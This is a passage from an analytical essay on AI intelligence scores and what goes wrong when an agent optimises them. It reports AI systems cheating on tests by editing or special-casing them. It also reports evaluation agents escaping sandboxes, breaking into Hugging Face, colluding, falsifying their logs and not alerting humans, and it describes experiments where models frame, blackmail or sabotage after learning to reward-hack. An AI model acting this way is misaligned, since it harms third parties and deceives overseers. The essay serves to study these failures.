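Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

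Ho and colleagues checked their capability score against time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

They also state that no single number can fully describe what a system can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* named the second dimension after this pattern. Highly specialised models may have a low ECI even if they are excellent in their own field.

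The choice of tests also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it roughly twice the weight, although the questions are the same. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores comes from the statistical model, so an agent that maximised expected ECI would choose gambles partly on the basis of a convention.

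An agent that pursued its own ECI would never finish, because the ECI has no maximum. But no benchmark score can exceed 100%, so an agent that scored 100% on every benchmark could raise its ECI much further only if somebody added harder tests. It would then have a reason to write such tests and persuade Epoch AI to adopt them. These are inferences from the formula.

### A score modelled on human tests

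*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory rather than from existing benchmarks. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to a total score out of 100.

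| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions, supports fixing the ten abilities in advance, because a developer then can't pass by picking the tests its system is good at. It also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether a system may rely on prompting.

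Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. GPT-5's total would fall to 50% if the three memory abilities counted double, or rise to 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics did instead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area, and compares models using averages that penalise weak areas to different degrees. GPT-5 would score zero under one such average, the geometric mean, because it stores no long-term memories.

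A maximiser scored on a plain total would work on whichever ability was easiest to improve. If it were scored on a geometric mean, it would usually work on its weakest ability, because a gain of a given size raises the geometric mean most when it is added to the lowest score.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, developers give a model a working memory that holds an enormous amount of text, and it seems to remember a whole project until the work goes on for weeks. This resembles the extremal Goodhart effect, because a sign of good memory in people stops being one in a machine with a very different design.

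### Whether AI systems have a general factor

A single score would be easier to defend if one underlying ability explained most of the differences between systems. In people, one statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in mental test scores.

The size of the factor depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. If each of K tests has the same positive correlation r with every other, the best single summary of the scores accounts for this share of the variation:

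(1 + (K − 1) × r)/K.

For four unrelated tests the share is 25%, and for four tests with correlations of 0.9 it is 92.5%.

Studies of AI systems have mostly found one large factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it explained 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead, roughly corresponding to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

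The factor may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it accounts for 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Models designed to reason at length seemed to do better on tests of deep search than of broad recall. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The analysis of 156 models is better evidence, and it supports one dominant factor.

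It is less clear what the factor consists of. Systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI points out that comparing old models with new ones therefore makes tests look more closely related than they are. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. His alternative statistical model explicitly includes size as a contributor to several separate abilities. The dominant factor then disappears, and his model predicts scores on unfamiliar tests better than scaling-law methods, which forecast performance from size.

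This matters if somebody chooses the factor as a target. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a real capacity that causes them. A maximiser can raise the summary by practising the tests, just as a teacher can coach pupils in exam technique. This is the causal Goodhart effect. If the factor mostly reflects size, selecting for it will also favour ever larger models, which need more chips and electricity. Taking resources is the first effect on the checklist, and here it follows from the measure even if no model has goals. Neither Krakauer nor Kearns discusses the factor as a target, so these points are inferences.

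### Whether benchmarks measure what their names promise

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its scores are evidence about what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately often, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the problems are clearly common.

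One example is a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results don't predict its performance with larger ones. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling questions to represent the whole range of a task, testing each component ability separately, and rephrasing questions to see whether the answers change.

Random error adds to the problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, and they warn that such rankings contain substantial measurement noise. With that many entrants, some of the top models will have been lucky, which is the regressional effect.

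Better design would make benchmarks more useful, but a valid test can still be a poor target. Researchers validate a test by studying how existing systems behave, and optimisation produces systems that behave differently. They would have to validate it again after each round of optimisation, though this is an inference that Bean and colleagues do not make.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

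Chollet's definition deals with coaching directly, because it gives less credit for skill that a system gained through extensive preparation. In simplified form, his measure is the average over all tasks of

value of the task × generalisation difficulty/(priors + experience).

The terms are as follows:

- The scope is the set of tasks that count towards the average.
- Priors are what the system knows about a task beforehand, as a share of the information a solution requires.
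- Experience is the relevant information the system receives during practice, measured in the same way.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that remains unexplained by the simplest perfect solution to the practice material.

Suppose the solution to a task takes 100 bits to describe, and half of it is new compared with the practice material. One system starts with 20 bits' worth of knowledge and receives 30 during practice, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A second system also starts with 20 bits but needs 80 from practice to become equally skilled, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Chollet's full formula also averages over different courses of practice.

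Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Υ does. The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet helped to create, approximate the idea. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation limits its test games to elementary knowledge that everyone shares, to try to keep priors equal. It uses the number of actions a system takes as a proxy for experience. About 500 members of the public also played, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels when it played with software that let it use OpenAI's own memory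 features.

This result is impressive by the test's own standard, because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even at games that AI systems could complete. But ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The measure is harder to defend as a target. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions during the game, but it can't measure what the system already learned in training. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. Under Chollet's definition, this would increase the system's priors and lower its score, but on the actual test it would raise the score. The test therefore works best while nobody has prepared for it, so ARC Prize has to keep inventing new tests.

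An agent maximising its own score on the full formula could exploit the denominator. If examiners estimated its prior knowledge by questioning it, it could raise its score by pretending to know less. In the example, halving its apparent priors from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise its ratio from 1 to 1.25 without any improvement in learning. It might also prefer a destructive experiment that taught it to solve a task in one attempt over several harmless experiments that supplied more information. Chollet mentions that energy, time and risk could also be measured, but his formula leaves them out. The measure is a useful test of whether a system can learn, provided that someone other than the system controls the tasks and estimates the priors. These conclusions about maximisers are inferences.

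### Scores that depend on more than the model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that pass a model its tasks and manage its memory. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra could save notes and carry them forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the harness condensed long records.

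| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard result. With the Provider Adapter, even Astra with no private reasoning scored 34 points higher than the best Standard result.

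OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising long records raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

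OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare companies on equal terms and believes a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable, but comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its launch coverage, where it compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness.

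Harnesses can give different scores without anyone optimising anything, so the difference is not by itself a Goodhart effect. It becomes one if a company tries many harnesses and publishes the best result. The effect is regressional because part of that result will be luck, and it is also adversarial if the company chooses a harness to mislead buyers.

How cheating is counted can matter even more. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher if a successful cheat counts as a success than if it counts as a failure. This is a causal effect, because cheating raises the score by means other than the ability being tested. No way of counting these attempts can show how well the model would have done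 without cheating.

The marking can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check a proposed fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

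That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and a system could do better only by guessing or remembering what the tests required. The faults would mostly add noise at ordinary scores, but near the top they could favour a system that remembers the answers better over one that programs better, which is an extremal effect. This is an inference from the audit's figures.

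### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Most benchmarks count both cheating and honest solutions as passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates them by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks with a written specification and tests, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the specification. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test requires it to reject 7.

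Each task had two versions, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. The systems were told to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test, so any system that passed had broken the instructions.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. On a set of 103 shorter programming problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

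Some systems edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that compared as equal to anything. One counted how often the test had called its function so that it could return different answers to the same input.

Cheating rates varied greatly with the circumstances. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, changing the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them but did not prevent the other ways of cheating.

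Editing the tests is a causal effect, like a teacher changing the marks. It would also be adversarial if the system pursued the score as its own goal, but the experiment can't establish this. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so some systems may have misjudged which demand mattered more. That explanation is less convincing under the strictest instructions, which explicitly prohibited forcing the code through the tests.

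An agent whose goal was its score would also have reasons to interfere with people. Anyone who repaired a faulty test or removed its access to the marking files would be an obstacle. ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with a human baseline, so an agent that could influence a future version would gain if the people who set the baseline played badly. It could mislead or tire them, or recruit slower players. These are inferences about a hypothetical agent, but real systems have already harmed outsiders during evaluations.

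### How well scores have tracked ability

Despite all this, benchmark scores have so far followed real improvements. Ho and colleagues found that their capability rankings broadly matched people's experience of using the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 on the test's Standard harness, which avoids the problem of comparing different software. On the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. ARC Prize sets the test and has no obvious reason to flatter the companies whose models take it.

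Scores can also badly understate a model's ability. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet the same model scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games.

This record is good evidence that benchmarks help people compare systems, but it depends on two checks that would be missing if an agent were told to maximise one permanent combination of tests. Krakauer notes that researchers replace benchmarks that are no longer useful within months. Customers also complain to companies when a high-scoring model does poor work.

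## How score-seeking AI systems have treated outsiders and users

Developers rewarded the systems in this section for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, not for maximising intelligence. Their conduct is therefore only indirect evidence about an agent whose target is an intelligence score. It is still relevant because anyone building a practical intelligence score would probably use tasks like these.

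An AI system that cheats on a test can hurt people even if it does nothing else wrong. A user who asks for working software may rely on code that only handles the test cases, as some systems' code did in ImpossibleBench. A system under pressure to score well is more worrying if it harms people who have nothing to do with the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software weaknesses. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

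METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They learned that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

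The agents downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face and shared private database records and code on their message board. They also took over computing space that another company's customer was renting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they entered other outside systems, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of such behaviour. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

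The attack began with tasks that nobody could complete as intended. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks.

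That didn't satisfy them, because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They started several large projects to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could have several reasons). The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60 agents and finding solutions or records for around 30. However, METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and considers these two motives hard to separate.

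As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. They attacked a company because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. METR's findings suggest that to predict how a score maximiser will treat outsiders, we need to know what it thinks its examiners measure, which may differ from what they actually measure.

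### What the agents knew and what held them back

METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task in the private reasoning they wrote before acting. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." This evidence contradicts an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

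Some agents held back from all or part of the attack. One judged it malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agents obeyed the veto, but many later broke into the company where researchers kept their data.

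No agent in METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, but they didn't look for one. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% showed interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in altering some part of their record, though METR found only small trials. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer and very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. But investigators later relied on the same records, so falsifying them to deceive a scorer can also deceive the people who oversee the system.

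When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. That rate may not hold for all the agents OpenAI launched, because those on the board were a small minority and most were there because they had already looked for ways to cheat.

METR's conclusions about motives are less certain than its counts of messages and participants. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model sometimes made errors or adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also redact the published report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

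### Training systems to game their scores

The incident shows what some agents did under pressure to score, but not whether learning to game scores had changed how they treated people. Experiments can test this by training a model to cheat on harmless tasks and then putting it in situations where it could hurt someone. When narrow training of this sort leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In the original example, from Betley and colleagues in 2025, a model trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

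In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate an assistant that gamed the scoring of harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. The models then gamed more realistic tasks they had not seen in training. Some, but not all, also began to misbehave in other ways. Because these models learned by imitation, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system discovers through rewards that cheating works.

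In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that could earn reward by cheating on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The researchers told the models about the cheats either by first training them on documents that described the cheats or by describing the cheats in their instructions. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to be aligned. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to this other misconduct.

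Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems based on ImpossibleBench, so cheating was the way to pass. The instructions hinted at how to do it. As a control, they trained the same model on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. They trained five models in each condition and measured their conduct in three ways:

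- A model working for a trading firm learns that the board will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model has the opportunity to frame one.
- A model learns that a company is about to install a monitoring system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information that it could use for blackmail to prevent this.
- An automated auditor, itself an AI, tests the model in 101 scenarios. Another AI rates it on eight kinds of misconduct, which include deceiving users and helping people do harm.

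The first two situations involve effects from the checklist, because framing the manager removes a person as an obstacle and blackmail steers someone's choices. Jose and Stastny averaged the eight ratings and the misconduct rates from the other two tests into one score.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem, and their misconduct had increased, with overall scores from 0.25 to 0.36. Models that never learned to cheat did not show this increase. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, had already worked in training by imitation.

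### Why the new framing may not be enough

Developers can't always control the instructions in later training, so Jose and Stastny tried to change a model's view of reward hacking beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when questioners challenged it.

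After learning to cheat, however, all four models with this preparation behaved worse than all five without it, with higher scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so this is unlikely to be chance. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and misconduct the model had already learned from ordinary text. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have expected the opposite result.

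The effect was also less consistent when researchers applied Anthropic's method to the open Olmo and GPT-OSS models in 2026. Many of the models learned to cheat, but their broader misconduct varied greatly. Two runs of the same small Olmo model, differing only in their random starting point, framed the human trader in 65% and 39% of trials. Larger models did so less often. Jose and Stastny note that this work found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

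Cheating did not lead to broader misconduct in another 2026 experiment, which used a wide range of coding tasks and gave the models no advance description of the cheats. The open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But training didn't increase their misconduct on six of the kinds of test that Anthropic had used, even when they were told during training that cheating was evil and then rewarded for it. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when they learned by imitation, so they weren't immune to it.

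Learning to cheat can make a system treat people worse, though it may not always do so. The type of training and the variety of cheats may matter more than the amount of cheating. Even a remedy that appears to work needs testing in many situations, because common interventions can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

### Indifference, self-image or a bad test

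One explanation for the harm is indifference. A system that pursues a score may give no weight to anything the score omits, like the maximiser in the energy example that left nothing for the habitat. This fits the Hugging Face attack well because the agents wanted information and the company happened to be a place where they might find it. Reinforcement learning may also direct a system's attention to the score. OpenAI found that during such training, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their work was graded or overseen, which its researchers call "metagaming".

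Indifference doesn't explain everything the agents did. The agent that vetoed the email gave some weight to a rule that wasn't part of the score. Others put their own tasks at risk in experiments that would help the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. They often had little to lose, because many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which may explain the rest.

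Another possible explanation is that a system that repeatedly cheats comes to behave like a character who breaks rules. In human writing, cheating often appears alongside other bad behaviour, so training on one could strengthen the other. This could happen without the system being conscious or having an opinion of itself.

The best evidence for this self-image explanation comes from inoculation prompting. Two groups of models cheated at nearly the same rate, but only the group that had learned to regard cheating as forbidden went on to treat people worse. If cheating had only taught the models to ignore whatever the score omits, how the cheating was described to them should have made little difference.

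Jose and Stastny also showed that such associations can be created. Before training, Llama did not strongly associate reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. They gave it about 19,000 documents claiming that systems that cheat tend to reason this way. After it learned to cheat, it gave such reasons significantly more often. OpenAI found a more direct sign of a changed self-image when it rewarded a version of o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow subject. In its reasoning, the model sometimes "misremembers" its role and describes itself as a misaligned character instead of ChatGPT.

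The Kimi and GPT-OSS results count against any general claim that cheating gives a model a bad character. Those models may have learned a collection of separate tricks. The reasoning that METR quotes from the Hugging Face agents is mostly about scorers, remaining time, and how to help other agents, and it also shows little sign of a bad character.

The tests may also be at fault. ExploitGym gave many agents impossible tasks, and some had days to look for a way round them. OpenAI's systems allowed the agents to communicate, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The laboratory experiments have weaknesses too, since their scenarios are artificial and AI judges can mistake a confused answer for a malicious one.

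Better test design would probably have prevented the attack, but poor design doesn't explain why the agents took the opportunity. People given impossible exam questions don't normally break into another company to find out how the exam is marked. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

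For now, indifference combined with a badly designed test seems the most likely explanation for the Hugging Face attack, while self-image better explains the experiments with altered instructions. Both could operate in the same system. If intelligence is the target, it matters which one dominates, because an indifferent system would harm people only when this helped its score, whereas one that had learned to see itself as a rule-breaker might harm them even when it gained nothing.

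### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one part of the situation at a time. The following comparison is an inference from the work above.

| Change to the situation | Indifference | Self-image | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming people can't raise the score | The system leaves them alone | Some harm continues | The system leaves them alone |
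| Every task is solvable, but cheating is still possible | It harms people when that is easier than honest work | Some harm continues | It works honestly |
| Training instructions allow cheating | Later conduct hardly changes | Later conduct improves | Later conduct hardly changes |

No published test has made these comparisons for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. METR couldn't question that model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it emerged suddenly. If earlier versions of the model had started cheating long before they began attacking outsiders, for example, researchers could look for what changed in between.

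It would also help to know whether a system behaves well only because it expects a reward for doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using artificial documents to give models contrasting beliefs, then comparing what they do. Suppose one copy of a model believes that its examiners penalise break-ins, and another believes that they ignore them. If only the second copy breaks into a company, expectations about the score probably restrained the first. If neither does, something other than the score may be restraining both. Jose and Stastny's results suggest caution, because a model can express a belief it learned from documents and still not act on it.

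## Amended targets: a stated goal, a limit on optimisation, or the abilities of others

Researchers have worked on three ways to repair the target: stating what the agent should achieve, limiting how hard it optimises, and scoring it on what other beings can do. Each fixes part of the problem, but also requires the designer to make a choice that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

### Measuring ability against a stated goal

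Instead of averaging over environments, one can start from a goal and ask how unlikely the agent's success would have been by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good).

Suppose an agent controls the heating in ten houses, each of which can be warm or cold. There are 1,024 possible outcomes, and the agent prefers more warm houses to fewer. Only one outcome is as good as warming all ten, so achieving it takes 10 bits of optimisation power. Eleven outcomes have at least nine warm houses, so warming nine takes 6.5 bits.

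An agent that prefers cold houses and freezes all ten also has 10 bits. The two agents are equally powerful by this measure, so what happens to the inhabitants depends only on the agents' goals. Even the goal of warm houses protects the inhabitants only indirectly, since ten warm, empty houses would satisfy it too.

The measure also requires someone to decide how likely each outcome is without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, assumes a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. If each of ten houses independently has a 90% chance of being warm by default, all ten will be warm about a third of the time. Warming them all therefore counts as only 1.5 bits of optimisation, while freezing them all counts as 33. An agent told to maximise its optimisation power, and left to choose its own goal, would score higher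 by freezing people. This is an inference, but it applies wherever people normally fare well, because harming them is then the less likely outcome.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so he doesn't equate it with these bits. One commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. This is a serious problem for a target, because an agent could raise its score by acquiring money as well as by thinking better. Requiring efficiency helps, but somebody has to decide how much each resource should count against the agent.

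### Goals that are easier to state than to achieve

Measuring optimisation power also requires knowing what the agent wants. Without that knowledge, any behaviour can look perfect. A stone looks perfect if we assume its goal is to lie still, and *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that very simple agents are optimal for some utility functions.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure called goal-directed intelligence that deals with this. It looks for the utility function U and prior beliefs ζ that give the highest value of

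g = C(cheapest policy that does at least as well) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

C is measured in bits and combines a program's length with the logarithms of the computing time and memory it needs. "At least as well" means achieving at least as much expected utility under U and ζ as the policy being measured. D is the KL divergence between a standard prior ζ₀, which favours simple environments, and the beliefs ζ.

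Suppose a policy presses 1,000 buttons in a random order that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A utility function that rewards exactly this order makes the policy optimal. But the function has to contain the order, so it also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and g is about zero. Now suppose another utility function takes 200 bits to describe, the beliefs are the standard ones, and every policy that does as well as the one being measured takes at least 700 bits. Then g is at least 500. On this account, an intelligent policy is much harder to produce than its goal is to state.

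The last term is meant to prevent the policy from being hidden in the beliefs, as happened with the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI followed an arbitrary policy to avoid a trap. Kosoy holds that the definition rules this out. Judging by the formula as written, however, the penalty seems too small. Suppose ζ gives 99% of its weight to a trap that punishes any departure from the 1,000 button presses, and 1% to ζ₀. The penalty is then at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however long the list of presses is. With a simple U, the policy would score nearly 1,000. Penalising the length of a full description of ζ, as the formula already does for U, should fix this.

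Kosoy's measure does have an advantage over Υ. In a version that ignores computing time, changing the reference machine changes g by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when g is large. Under Υ, changing the machine can move the same agent's score from near the lowest possible to near the highest.

But g measures only how well a policy serves some goal, so a policy that designs medicines and one that designs poisons could have the same score. An agent maximising its own g would look for a goal that was easy to state and hard to achieve, regardless of how it affected anyone else. Designers could instead average over many goals. A comment on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes a definition of this kind by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which measures ability relative to a distribution over goals as well as environments. The designers would then have to choose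 the distribution. If it gives similar weight to a goal and its reverse, a high score is again a poor guide to how the agent will treat people.

### Choosing from the top fraction

Designers could have the agent pursue its score less hard, whatever the score is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. The motivating example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades people would make. It ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction, q.

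If q is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ expected harm under the base distribution / q.

Suppose a company wants to raise an AI system's intelligence score and takes as its base distribution the plans that human engineers would write. One plan in a million secretly takes over a hospital's computers and does €50 million of damage. A plan picked at random has an expected harm of €50 from this source. With q at 1%, the chance of picking the hospital plan rises to at most one in 10,000, and the expected harm to at most €5,000. If the hospital plan scored best, a maximiser would choose it with certainty.

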